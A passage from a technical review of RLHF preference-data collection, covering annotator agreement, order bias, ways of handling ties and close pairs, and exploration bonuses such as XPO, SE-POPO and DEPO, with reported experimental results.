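The same data show a possible order effect. The second response won 41.6% of the comparisons and the first won 36.5%, with no overall winner in the rest. Most of the 5.1-point difference came from slight preferences, which favoured the second response in 18.5% of all comparisons and the first in 14.8%. The second response won 56% of slight preferences and 52% of stronger ones.

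A small bias towards one position would produce this pattern. Suppose the second position adds 0.5 to a response's score. In an exact tie, each response wins 38% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. If one response is better by 3 points, it wins 92% of the time when it comes first and 97% when it comes second. Choices that flip with the order therefore mostly indicate a close pair or a careless reader.

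Wang and colleagues mention another possible cause, that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Showing the same pairs in both orders would separate the two explanations. This check matters even more when a model does the labelling, because earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite found position biases of 25% to 75% in model judges.

### Agreement on equally good reports

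In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to compare long research reports by six AI systems, mostly on questions in computer science. An expert read three reports at a time, which took 45 to 50 minutes, and ranked them, with ties allowed. Two experts judged each set of three. The table shows how often the two agreed on a pair of reports.

| Systems compared | Agreement |
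|---|---|
| The highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked | 73.1% |
| One high, one middle and one low | 64.1% |
| The three highest-ranked | 57.0% |
| The two highest-ranked | 55.3% |
| All six | 55.0% |

Agreement was lower when the systems being compared were similar in quality. The study did not follow systems over time, so it cannot show that agreement falls as they improve, although Llama 2's weekly batches suggest that it would. The experts also judged only 600 pairs of reports, or about 40 per pairing of systems if the sampling was even, so chance could explain part of the 18-point difference between the top and fourth rows.

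The low agreement also depends on how one counts ties. Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement whenever one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. They report that giving these cases half credit would raise overall agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%, but half credit could raise it to at most 77.5%. The 82.9% figure fits full credit instead, which would mean the experts picked opposite winners for only 17% of pairs. A collector who allows ties should count opposite winners separately, because a tie against a narrow win is a much smaller disagreement.

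### Separating careless labels, ties and real disagreement

An even split in the labels can come from careless reading, true indifference, or firm but opposing preferences. One anonymous choice per person isn't enough to tell which of these is the cause, but asking the same people again can help.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that person $i$ picks response A each time they see the pair. Two independent choices by that person match with probability $p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2$. Choices by two people picked at random match with probability $\bar p^2 + (1-\bar p)^2$, where $\bar p$ is the average over everyone. Averaging the first expression over people and subtracting the second gives

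$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

If half the readers always choose the rhyming goldfish poem and half always choose the other, readers agree with their own earlier choices 100% of the time and with one another 50% of the time. If everyone is indifferent between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", both rates are 50%. The difference between the two rates therefore measures how much preferences vary from person to person.

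Careless labelling also makes both rates low, so repeats alone cannot distinguish it from a tie. To detect it, a collector can mix in some pairs with an obvious winner, such as a correct answer and gibberish. Labels on these pairs teach the reward model almost nothing, but they show which labellers are reading the candidates. The collector should also swap the order of the candidates when repeating a pair, because someone who always clicks on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

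| Reason for the split | Same person asked again | Same person, order reversed | Pairs with an obvious winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless labels | Choice often changes | May pick the same position | Makes mistakes |
| True tie | Choice often changes | May pick the same position | Picks the better response |
| Real disagreement | Choice stays the same | Picks the same response | Picks the better response |

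This check does not need many labels. If one person labels each of 200 pairs twice and a second person labels them once, the 600 labels give each agreement rate a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a batch of ties from a batch of firm disagreements, but not to classify any single pair. The repeat labels should come some days later, so that people do not just remember their answers. Both rates must come from the same pairs and people. The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and the 73% agreement between the labelers of Ouyang and colleagues come from different tasks, so their difference would be meaningless.

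The experts in the study of research reports seemed to have different tastes. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's rankings with their ratings of separate qualities. One expert's rankings most closely matched their ratings of relevance and coverage, while another expert gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that labels often do not reflect genuine preferences. They describe a middle case between having no opinion and having a firm one, in which people construct a preference while answering, based on whatever seems relevant at that moment. A collector can test for such a preference by rewording the question without changing its meaning, since the preference may then change.

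They also describe a problem that does not show up when the same person labels a pair again. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will be consistent but they will keep disagreeing. Clearer instructions would help where more labels would not. Inconsistency does not always average out either. In their experiments on two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

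### Discarding close pairs

Meta discarded the labels on similar responses when it trained Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that annotators compared responses from two different models and graded the strength of their preference on four levels. Meta trained both the reward model and the DPO policy only on pairs with one of the top two grades.

Meta also tried to get more contrast from each prompt. For some prompts, annotators improved the chosen response by editing it or telling the model what to change, and the edited version was ranked above both the chosen and the rejected responses. An edit can turn a near-tie into a useful pair because it adds a difference the annotator considers an improvement. As the model improved, Meta made the prompts more complex and targeted areas where it was still weak.

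Discarding pairs by grade, like filtering by reward gap, removes pairs such as the two poems along with the near-duplicates. The collector has also already paid for the discarded labels. If annotators give the top two grades to only 40% of pairs, each usable label costs two and a half times as much as if every pair were kept.

Filtering by grade also makes the remaining preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose the true reward gap is $g$, people perceive it with the noise of the Bradley-Terry model, and they call a preference clear only if the perceived gap exceeds a cut-off $t$. Among the labels that survive, the odds in favour of the better response are

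$$\frac{\sigma(g-t)}{\sigma(-g-t)},$$

which rise from $e^g$ with no cut-off towards $e^{2g}$ as the cut-off grows. If 60% of all labels favour A, a cut-off of 1 raises its share of the surviving labels to 64%, and a very high cut-off raises it to 69%. In the limit, the reward model learns twice the true gap. That has the same effect on the best policy as halving the KL weight $\beta$, so it adds to mode collapse.

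A collector with several labels per pair can filter by disagreement instead. Wang and colleagues took the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these were more than two points apart. They then averaged the three grades and dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. This rise isn't evidence that the data improved, because keeping the most similar grades is bound to increase agreement.

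Their training results are better evidence. The best reward model trained on the filtered data scored 93.7 on RewardBench. Restoring the pairs with widely spread grades lowered the score to 92.7, and using all the grades instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3. But they also used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to report, so differences of about a point are only modest evidence. Widely spread grades can also reflect real disagreement, and a reward model trained without such pairs may do better on a benchmark while learning less about where its users disagree.

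### Keeping close pairs but weakening their effect

A collector can keep close pairs and change how strongly they affect training. Ordinary training pushes the two scores apart equally hard whether the label is "slightly better" or "much better". The alternatives are easiest to compare by their losses, where $\Delta$ is the predicted score of the winner minus that of the loser.

**Allowing ties.** One extension of the Bradley-Terry model assumes that people declare a tie when the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold $t$. The two responses then win with probabilities $\sigma(g-t)$ and $\sigma(-g-t)$, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. When the responses are equally good, a tie option can give up to 19% more information about the gap than a forced choice, and this maximum occurs when a third of the answers are ties. If people declare ties 80% of the time, the tie option gives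 about 35% less information than a forced choice.

That supports Wang and colleagues' reason for leaving the option out, which was to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. They did let annotators mark both responses as invalid, and excluded those judgements. This label is useful because a collector might replace a pair of equally bad answers but accept a pair of equally good ones.

**Adding a margin.** Touvron and colleagues added a margin $m$, based on the preference grade, to the loss, which becomes $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$. The winner's score must then exceed the loser's by more when people have a stronger preference. With margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades, the helpfulness reward model's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest pairs but fell from 54.5% to 54.3% on the closest. Overall accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. The margin also split the reward scores into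 two extreme groups, which could disrupt reinforcement learning. Meta dropped it for Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the benefit shrank as the data grew.

**Weighting by strength.** Wang and colleagues instead multiply the loss by the grade $m$, giving $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$. A "much better" label (grade 3) counts as much as three copies of a "slightly better" label (grade 1). They expect this to limit the damage from mistaken labels, since people make more mistakes on close pairs. Weighting raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7, while a margin left it at 91.5. When they started from a model already trained on separate ratings, the scores were 92.7 for the ordinary loss, 93.0 with a margin and 93.7 with weights.

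The same changes made almost no difference to DPO. On Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult prompts, the policies scored 52.8 with the ordinary loss, 52.6 with a margin and 52.9 with weights. These differences are well within the margin of error.

**Softening the label.** A soft label replaces a certain winner with a probability $q$, and the loss becomes

$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

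The loss for a soft label $q$ is lowest when the score gap is $\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is about 0.4 for a label of 0.6. With a hard label, a model fitting a single pair can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap without limit. A declared tie is a soft label of 0.5, so training moves the two scores toward each other.

Repeated labels are a natural source for $q$. If three of five people choose A, the collector can use 0.6. With one label per pair, the collector can estimate $q$ from how often a second person agrees. Suppose each label picks the better response with the same probability $q$, independently of the others. Two labels then agree with probability $a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which gives

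$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \sqrt{2a-1}\big).$$

An agreement rate of 73% implies that about 84% of labels are correct, and a rate of 55% implies about 66%. A collector could measure agreement separately for each grade and give "slightly better" a softer label than "much better".

The table compares the methods when the reward model already scores the winner 1 point above the loser. Each number shows how strongly the label pushes the scores apart, and a negative number means the label pulls them together. "Slightly better" has a grade of 1 and a soft label of 0.65, and "much better" has a grade of 3 and a soft label of 0.95.

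| Method | "Slightly better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Discard slight preferences | 0 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Weight by strength | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Soft label | −0.08 | 0.22 |
| Slight preferences recorded as ties | −0.23 | 0.27 |

With these grades, a margin gives a slight preference more influence on training than it would have under the ordinary loss. A margin suits a developer who wants larger score gaps in clear pairs, but it does not protect against noise in close pairs unless the lowest grade has a margin of zero, as in Llama 2. Of the methods here, only soft labels and ties can correct a reward model that already exaggerates a small difference.

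The right method also depends on why the votes split. Careless labels are worth replacing, or discarding if nobody can relabel the pair. A true tie should stay labelled as a tie, because that label trains the reward model to score the two responses similarly. When annotators really disagree, a soft label of 0.5 avoids declaring a false winner, but it records their firm, opposing preferences as indifference, so the collector should also keep a record of who chose which response.

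DPO can cause trouble on close pairs even when the label is right, because the two responses share so many tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that formatting tokens common to both responses sometimes led the policy to repeat itself at the end of an answer or to stop abruptly. Meta left these tokens out of the loss and added a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response, because DPO alone can lower it.

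### Similarity and noise in larger reward models

Filtering out similar pairs may help small reward models more than large ones. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) measured how similar the two responses in each pair were by comparing their embeddings. They trained reward models either on pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.8 or on the same number of random pairs. For a model with 350 million parameters, the dissimilar pairs often gave better accuracy. For models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the choice made little difference.

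One possible reason is that a larger model can use a small but important difference, such as the word "not" in "Do not take this with food". Filtering by embedding similarity would discard such pairs along with the near-duplicates. The random samples also contained many dissimilar pairs, which limits how much the filter could have helped. The result is evidence against filtering by embeddings for larger models, but it does not show that larger models learn from near-duplicates.

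The later results of Li and Khashabi and of Lin and colleagues also suggest that it is better to filter by quality than by wording or topic.

Shen and colleagues also flipped labels at random. If the true chance of a win is $p$ and a share $f$ of labels flip, the chance in the new data is

$$p' = f + (1-2f)\,p.$$

With 30% of labels flipped, a 90% favourite becomes a 66% favourite. The better response still wins most comparisons, but the reward gap that fits the labels falls from 2.2 to 0.66. The trained reward models behaved similarly. Their predictions moved towards 50% as the noise increased, while their accuracy held up fairly well until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong.

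With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but these percentages understate the loss in some cases. If the best accuracy is 70%, random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, achieves 71% of it, so a model that keeps 79% has lost most of what it learnt. The 79% figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, which contained many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback.

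Random flips are also less harmful than the errors people make on close pairs. They affect every pair equally and favour neither response, so enough labels can still reveal the right order. A habit of choosing the second response, or the shorter one, biases the labels on many close pairs in the same direction. More labels would make the reward model more confident in that habit, and the model's accuracy on held-out labels from the same people could even rise.

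## Exploring during training

A rule for choosing pairs can only choose among responses the policy has produced. Suppose one good kind of response has a probability of 1 in 1,000. It appears in about 0.2% of random pairs and 1.6% of pools of sixteen. If a collector labels one pair for each of 10,000 prompts, about 20 of those pairs would include it if they were drawn at random, and at most about 160 would if a perfect rule chose each pair from a pool of sixteen.

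One round of training can remove most of those chances. With so few comparisons, the reward model may easily score the response too low. Suppose it scores the response 0.46 points below the policy's usual answers, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 39%. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the response's probability by $e^{-4.6}$, or about a hundredth. Its probability is then 1 in 100,000, and it appears about once in 50,000 random pairs or once in 6,250 pools of sixteen, so very few labels can correct the mistake.

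The loss can be large. If people would score the response 1 point above the rest, it would win 73% of its comparisons, and the best policy would produce it 96% of the time. Mode collapse leaves many acceptable responses as rare as this one. To recover them, the developer has to make the policy explore, that is, produce responses because they are untested.

### When the policy's own randomness is not enough

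Most online training explores passively, meaning that the collector samples from the current policy and does nothing to encourage new responses. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can fail badly, using an example with only two possible answers and a reference model that rarely gives the better one. For at least the first $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ labels, online DPO has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best possible value of the penalised objective. That is about 6 labels when the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.05, 259 when it is 0.02 and 134,000 when it is 0.01.

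The exponential arises because a small KL penalty lets a rare response with a higher reward dominate the best policy. A response with reference probability $q$ and a reward lead of $g$ does so once $q\,e^{g/\beta}$ exceeds about 1. With a lead of 1, that happens even if $q is only 1 in 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1, or 1 in 485 million when $\beta$ is 0.05. Lowering $\beta$ therefore makes it worth finding responses that passive sampling would almost never produce.

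The proof uses an unfavourable reference model for each $\beta$, so it can't be used to predict how many labels ordinary training needs. If the better answer has a probability of 1 in 10, it will soon appear whatever $\beta$ is.

### Adding optimism to DPO

The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is optimism. When the data leave an option's reward uncertain, the learner assumes the reward is high and tries the option. The attempt yields a high reward if the assumption is right and useful data if it is wrong.

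Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, does this with one extra term in the DPO loss. In each round, the collector samples one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference model, and a person compares them. Training then minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{(i)} + \kappa \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\kappa$ is the weight of the exploration bonus. The second sum lowers the probability of responses that the reference model already produces.

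Suppose the reference model gives A 60% of the time, B 39.9% and C 0.1%, and every label so far compares A with B. The DPO loss depends only on how the ratio of A to B has changed from the reference model. A policy that gives A 30%, B 20% and C 50% therefore fits the labels almost exactly as well as the reference model does. The new term favours this second policy because it halves the probability of A and B. The next batch will contain many samples of C, and if people dislike them, training on the new labels will lower C's probability again.

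The identity behind DPO explains why this counts as optimism. Up to a constant,

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log \pi(\tilde y \mid x)\big] = \beta \log Z(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,\tilde y)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the highest value the penalised objective can reach, and the second is the reference model's average reward. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, XPO favours the one that implies the most room for improvement.

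XPO's guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the set of policies under consideration includes the best one, and that no policy's probability for a response differs from the reference model's by more than a fixed factor. Under these assumptions, the number of labels grows with a coverability coefficient, $C$. $C$ is the smallest number for which one distribution can give every response at least $1/C$ of the probability that any policy under consideration gives it. In the two-answer example, $C$ is at most 2 because an even split gives each answer a probability of 1/2, however rarely the reference model gives one of them.

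This removes the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ but leaves one on the range of rewards, $R$. The error bound contains $e^{2R}$, so the bound on the number of labels contains $e^{4R}$. The new objective is also harder to optimise than ordinary DPO's, and Xie and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow as $\beta$ shrinks.

### Choosing a strong enough rival

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the remaining exponential scaling to comparisons with weak rivals, whose outcomes are too predictable to provide much information. By the information formula, measuring a response's score with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 100 labels against an equally good rival, about 1,400 against one 4 points worse, and about 75,000 against one 8 points worse.

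They change both the bonus and the rival. Their bonus is the policy's own estimate of how often it would beat a chosen rival policy,

$$\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{rival}}}\big[\sigma\big(s_\pi(x,y) - s_\pi(x,y')\big)\big],$$

where $s_\pi$ is the score that DPO computes from the policy and the reference model. A win rate cannot exceed 100%, so there is little to gain from imagining an enormous reward. Raising the imagined gap from 5 to 10 adds less than one percentage point.

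The full method, SE-POPO, trains in stages, with the reference model as the first rival and the policy from each stage as the next rival. Even against a weak rival, the labels suffice to find a policy that is better by a constant amount. After about $R$ stages, the rival is good enough for close comparisons. The number of labels then grows as $R^7$ instead of exponentially in $R$. With $R$ at 10, $R^7$ is 10 million and $e^{4R}$ is about $2 \times 10^{17}$, although both bounds leave out other factors. The main proof assumes that the chance of winning is a linear function of known features and that $\beta$ shrinks as labels accumulate.

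The two theories give conflicting advice about the second response. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop their method from exploring, even if the reference model covers the good responses well. Their proof allows the second response to come from any fixed policy or from a mixture of past ones. Chen and colleagues tested ordinary DPO both ways. After three rounds, the policy beat its starting model 91.2% of the time when both responses came from the latest policy, and 89.4% when one came from the starting model. Drawing the second response from an older policy guarantees some contrast, but the contrast becomes predictable as the current policy improves. One compromise is to use the same older policy for a whole stage and then replace it.

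Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) arrive at a different mixture in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* by analyzing how fast DPO converges. They assume a short list of responses and exactly known preference probabilities. If training draws pairs evenly from the list, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step. If half of the training signal instead comes from pairs that match a probably good response with a probably bad one, the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. A practical version improved on standard DPO by 7.4% on a safety dataset. The theory covers how quickly a policy learns about responses already on the list, so it does not help find responses missing from it.

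### Whether the bonuses favour rare responses

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the standard theoretical formula for an exploration bonus is not optimistic. To count as optimistic, they require a bonus to give more encouragement to responses that earlier policies rarely sampled. The standard formula instead favours reward models for which the best policy achieves a high value of the penalised objective. That value is $\beta \log Z(x)$, and adding the same constant to every score can raise it by any amount without changing the predicted preferences or the best policy. They prove that training with this bonus leads to the same policies as training without it.

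If a developer replaces the KL penalty with certain other measures of distance, using the formula is worse than not using it, because it pushes the model hardest toward responses that the reference model already produces often.

The criticism applies to the formula more than to the methods people run. XPO's extra term subtracts the reference model's average reward, so a constant added to every score cancels. Li and colleagues accept that XPO's practical bonus, and SE-POPO's, satisfy their condition. Their own framework gives a family of valid bonuses that also work with other distance measures. With a KL penalty, the simplest one is

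$$-\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

which takes probability away from a response in proportion to how often the reference model produces it.

In practice, all these bonuses use rarity under the reference model as a stand-in for uncertainty. But in later rounds, people may already have compared a response hundreds of times even if the reference model rarely writes it. Gibberish is also rare, but it takes few labels to learn that it is bad.

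### Measuring what past comparisons have covered

In May 2026, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a bonus called DEPO that depends on the comparisons collected so far. They represent each response by the average of a frozen language model's internal activations. If $d$ is the difference between two responses' features, the uncertainty of the comparison is

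$$b = \gamma \sqrt{d^\top V^{-1} d}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s d_s d_s^\top,$$

where the sum runs over past pairs, $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $V$ invertible, and $\gamma$ sets the scale.

Suppose there are two features, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, and 100 past pairs differed by 1 on the first feature and not at all on the second. A new pair that differs by 1 on only the first feature has an uncertainty of 0.1, while one that differs by 1 on only the second has an uncertainty of 1. If the difference on the second feature is only 0.01, the uncertainty is 0.01, so near-duplicates get almost no bonus even on an untested feature.

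In theory, DEPO adds $b$ to the score difference inside SE-POPO's bonus, so the policy gains by producing responses whose comparison with the rival is uncertain. Computing this exactly requires fresh samples throughout training, which is slow. The version that Zhang and colleagues trained instead adds up

$$\kappa\,\sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} + b\right)$$

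over past rival responses $y'$. This changes what the bonus does. The policy cannot alter $b$, so it can increase the sum only by making past responses more probable, whereas XPO makes them less probable. The uncertainty strengthens that push only for a response whose DPO score has already fallen below $-b/2$. The trained bonus therefore mainly keeps the policy from abandoning poorly tested responses too early. A response that nobody has sampled gets no direct help.

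The theory assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a reward that is linear in known features, and a finite set of candidate reward functions. Its bound again contains an exponential in the scale of the reward. Zhang and colleagues give a second bound for data that vary in every direction and present it as tighter. However, their feature differences have length at most 1, so with $D$ features the average variation cannot exceed $1/D$ in every direction at once. Under that limit, the second bound's growth rate is no better than the first's, so the case for DEPO rests on its experiments.

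### What the bonuses gained

Zhang and colleagues compared the main methods on one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds of training, using a reward model to supply the labels. The first results column below gives the win rate against the starting model on new prompts of the same kind, as judged by the same reward model. The second gives the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score, which uses a different judge.

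| Method | Same judge, similar prompts | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, no bonus | 72.5% | 36.1% |
| XPO | 72.9% | 38.2% |
| SE-POPO | 73.2% | 40.1% |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 41.6% |

The gains are much larger under the other judge. Chen and colleagues, who used the same setup, argue that testing with a different judge gives little information about how well a method works in practice, because the people who give feedback are normally also the people the model should please. By that standard, the first column matters more, and its values differ by at most 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues also found that XPO and SE-POPO led to answers about 4% longer than DPO's, which they explain as a side effect of lowering the probability of earlier responses.

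XPO's advantage is not reliable. Its original paper reports only a preliminary experiment, in which XPO needed much less preference data to match versions of DPO. When Li and colleagues tested XPO with another reward model, it beat DPO by 1.3 points on a Mistral model and lost by 0.7 points on a Llama model. The best of their own bonuses gained 2.6 and 1.9 points on the same two models. Measured by a count of distinct word sequences, the responses hardly became more varied, though more of them had low probability under the reference model.

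The benefit should be greatest where good answers are rare, and two experiments support this. Li and colleagues took about 17,000 mathematics problems, removed about 5,000 that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve within two attempts, and trained on the rest, using a program to check the answers. On problems from AIME 2025, a competition for school students, the chance of at least one correct answer in sixteen attempts rose from 23% with DPO to between 28% and 29% with the three bonuses. On a set of olympiad problems, it rose from 58% to as much as 66%. Each training pair needed one correct and one wrong answer, so problems that the model never solved produced no training pairs.

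The second experiment used programming problems, with test results as the labels. DEPO solved 18.8% of the medium problems on the first attempt, compared with 14.5% for DPO and 15.2% for XPO. On the hard problems, DEPO beat DPO by only one percentage point, 9.7% to 8.7%.

DEPO's pairs also differed in more ways than DPO's. The ten directions with the most variation accounted for 59% of the total variation, compared with 69% for DPO. This is the most direct sign that an exploration bonus changed what a model could learn from the labels. But none of these tests used human labels, and the Gemma experiment that needed a tenth of the usual labels used no exploration bonus. For ordinary prompts, changing which pairs people label has saved more labels than changing what the policy explores.

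### Practising before the first comparison

Researchers who train simulated robots from comparisons face the same problem at the start. An untrained robot moves at random, so two short clips of it twitching on the floor look much alike, and a person has little basis for preferring either.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, let the robot practise first without any feedback. For 10,000 steps, it earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited,

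$$r_{\mathrm{practice}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s$ describes the robot's current position and movement, and $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th most similar state in its records. The reward is higher the further the robot gets from familiar states. Comparisons begin only after this practice. Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards of all past experience, so that the robot can keep learning from it.

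In the main tests, a program that knew the true reward gave the labels. With 1,400 labels on three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained directly on the true reward. The earlier method of Christiano and colleagues, rebuilt with a newer algorithm and given up to 2,100 labels, fell short of its own version trained on the true reward, but the two methods differ in more than the practice phase. On a four-legged robot, recalculating old rewards helped a lot, and adding practice helped further. Adding practice to the earlier method improved two of its three tasks.

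Choosing pairs by uncertainty helped on the four-legged robot task but not on the two simpler tasks. When the researchers labelled the pairs themselves, 50 comparisons were enough to teach a one-legged robot a backflip. With 200, a two-legged robot learned to walk on both legs, whereas with the standard hand-written reward it had learned to get the maximum score while walking on only one.

Practice of this kind isn't guided by human preferences, so a robot can end up practicing movements that nobody would prefer. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method called RUNE that continues exploring after feedback begins. It trains several reward models and gives the robot extra reward where they disagree. In the earlier example of four candidates, a weight of 1 on disagreement would make B worth 3.22 and A only 2, so the robot would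 try B more often.

RUNE's tests used simulated manipulation tasks and a scripted teacher that labeled according to one consistent goal. Disagreement between reward models may be a poorer guide when the labels come from a crowd, as it was when Zhou and Biyik used it to choose pairs.

PEBBLE's practice phase doesn't carry over directly to language models. A robot's body limits how strange its movements can be, but a language model rewarded only for unfamiliar text could earn the reward by producing random characters. Methods for text therefore combine variety with some measure of quality.

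### Training the policy to stay varied

A developer can also change the training objective so that acceptable responses don't become rare in the first place. Slocum and colleagues, who blame the KL penalty for lost variety, split it into two parts with separate weights. Their method, soft preference learning, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

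Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, which is high when it spreads its probability widely. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is high when the policy writes responses that the reference model finds unlikely. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, this is the ordinary objective. In general, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\alpha}.$$

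In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer A, the reference model is equally likely to produce either response, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After ordinary training, the model produces A 98% of the time. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 lowers this to 88%, and raising it to 1 lowers it to 60%, which matches the share of people who prefer A.

The same change makes rare responses more common. If one of two equally good kinds of response has a reference probability of 1 in 1,000, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 raises that probability to about 3%. The chance that a pool of sixteen contains a response of that kind then rises from 1.6% to 39%. Poor responses can also become more common. A rare response half a point worse than the common one would almost vanish under ordinary training, but here its probability rises from 0.1% to about 0.26%, even though the reward model has scored it correctly.

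The formula resembles a temperature of $\alpha/\beta$ applied to whole responses instead of single tokens, which avoids much of the damage that a high token temperature does. Slocum and colleagues tested their method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, pairing each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of variety. It balanced quality and variety better than raising the token temperature did in all nine pairings, and better than methods that drop unlikely tokens before sampling in six. Quality still fell when they raised $\alpha$ far enough.

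In their mathematics tests, the extra variety helped on hard grade-school problems but not on easy or medium ones, where DPO did better. With 128 attempts at each hard problem, the method solved 10% more than DPO, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result. The hard problems were only part of a sample of 200, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep the DPO loss but change how they choose the training pairs. For each prompt, they sample a pool of responses and score them with a reward model. A threshold $\rho$ defines a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. The winner is the most unusual response in the high group, and the loser is the most typical one in the low group. Setting $\rho$ to zero pairs the best response with the worst, and raising it to 50% places every response in one of the two groups.

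One test was to invent a person and give their first name, birthplace and job in a fixed format. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model named more than a tenth of its characters Astrid. The table shows the number of distinct names, places and jobs, each divided by the number of valid answers and then averaged.

| Training | Distinct details | Valid answers | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
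| None | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% | 0.139 |
| Online Diverse Preference Optimization | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

The method produced six times as much variety as DPO without lowering measured quality. This test counted every valid answer as equally good, so varying the valid answers could not lower the score. With $\rho$ at 30%, the method's lists of five keywords for a story were 74.6% more varied than DPO's but scored 6.4% lower. For full stories, a $\rho$ of 10% gave slightly more variety than DPO at nearly the same quality, while 50% gave the most variety but a lower score than the model had before training.

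These pairs work well for training a policy but should not be used to train a reward model. When names are equally valid, the method marks the rarer one as the winner, although nobody prefers it, so a reward model would learn that unusual names are better. The method can also make a rare response more common in later rounds only after that response has appeared at least once. A response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in a pool of 100.

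### The price of exploring

Exploration means showing people responses that the current evidence does not favour, and most of them will be worse than usual. Suppose a bonus raises the rare good response from 0.1% to 1% of samples, but also makes 19% of samples unusual and poor. Out of 10,000 random pairs, about 200 would contain the good response instead of 20, but about 3,400 would contain at least one poor response. Choosing pairs from a larger pool can reduce the number of poor responses that paid labellers see. If the labels come from customers using a live product, those customers get poor responses while trying to do something else.

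Too strong a bonus also harms the trained policy. When Zhang and colleagues doubled DEPO's bonus from its best setting, the win rate on similar prompts fell from 74.1% to 72.4%, no better than ordinary DPO, which has no bonus. On more general prompts it fell from 92.8% to 89.6%. The bonus is unlikely to have caused the temporary drop in the second round on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that exploration did. Ordinary DPO dropped the furthest.

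The pairs also become less on-policy, because an exploring policy generates responses that the final model may never give. A developer can limit this by exploring heavily in early rounds and collecting the last labels from the policy without an exploration bonus.

Exploration is an inefficient way to find a missing kind of response when the developer already knows what it is. A person can write the response, or another model can supply it, and one labelled pair then provides a comparison that might have taken 50,000 random pairs to find. Such responses have the same off-policy problems as data from any outside source, including clues to who wrote them. An exploration bonus is more useful for finding gaps that nobody has noticed.

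## Errors left in the trained model

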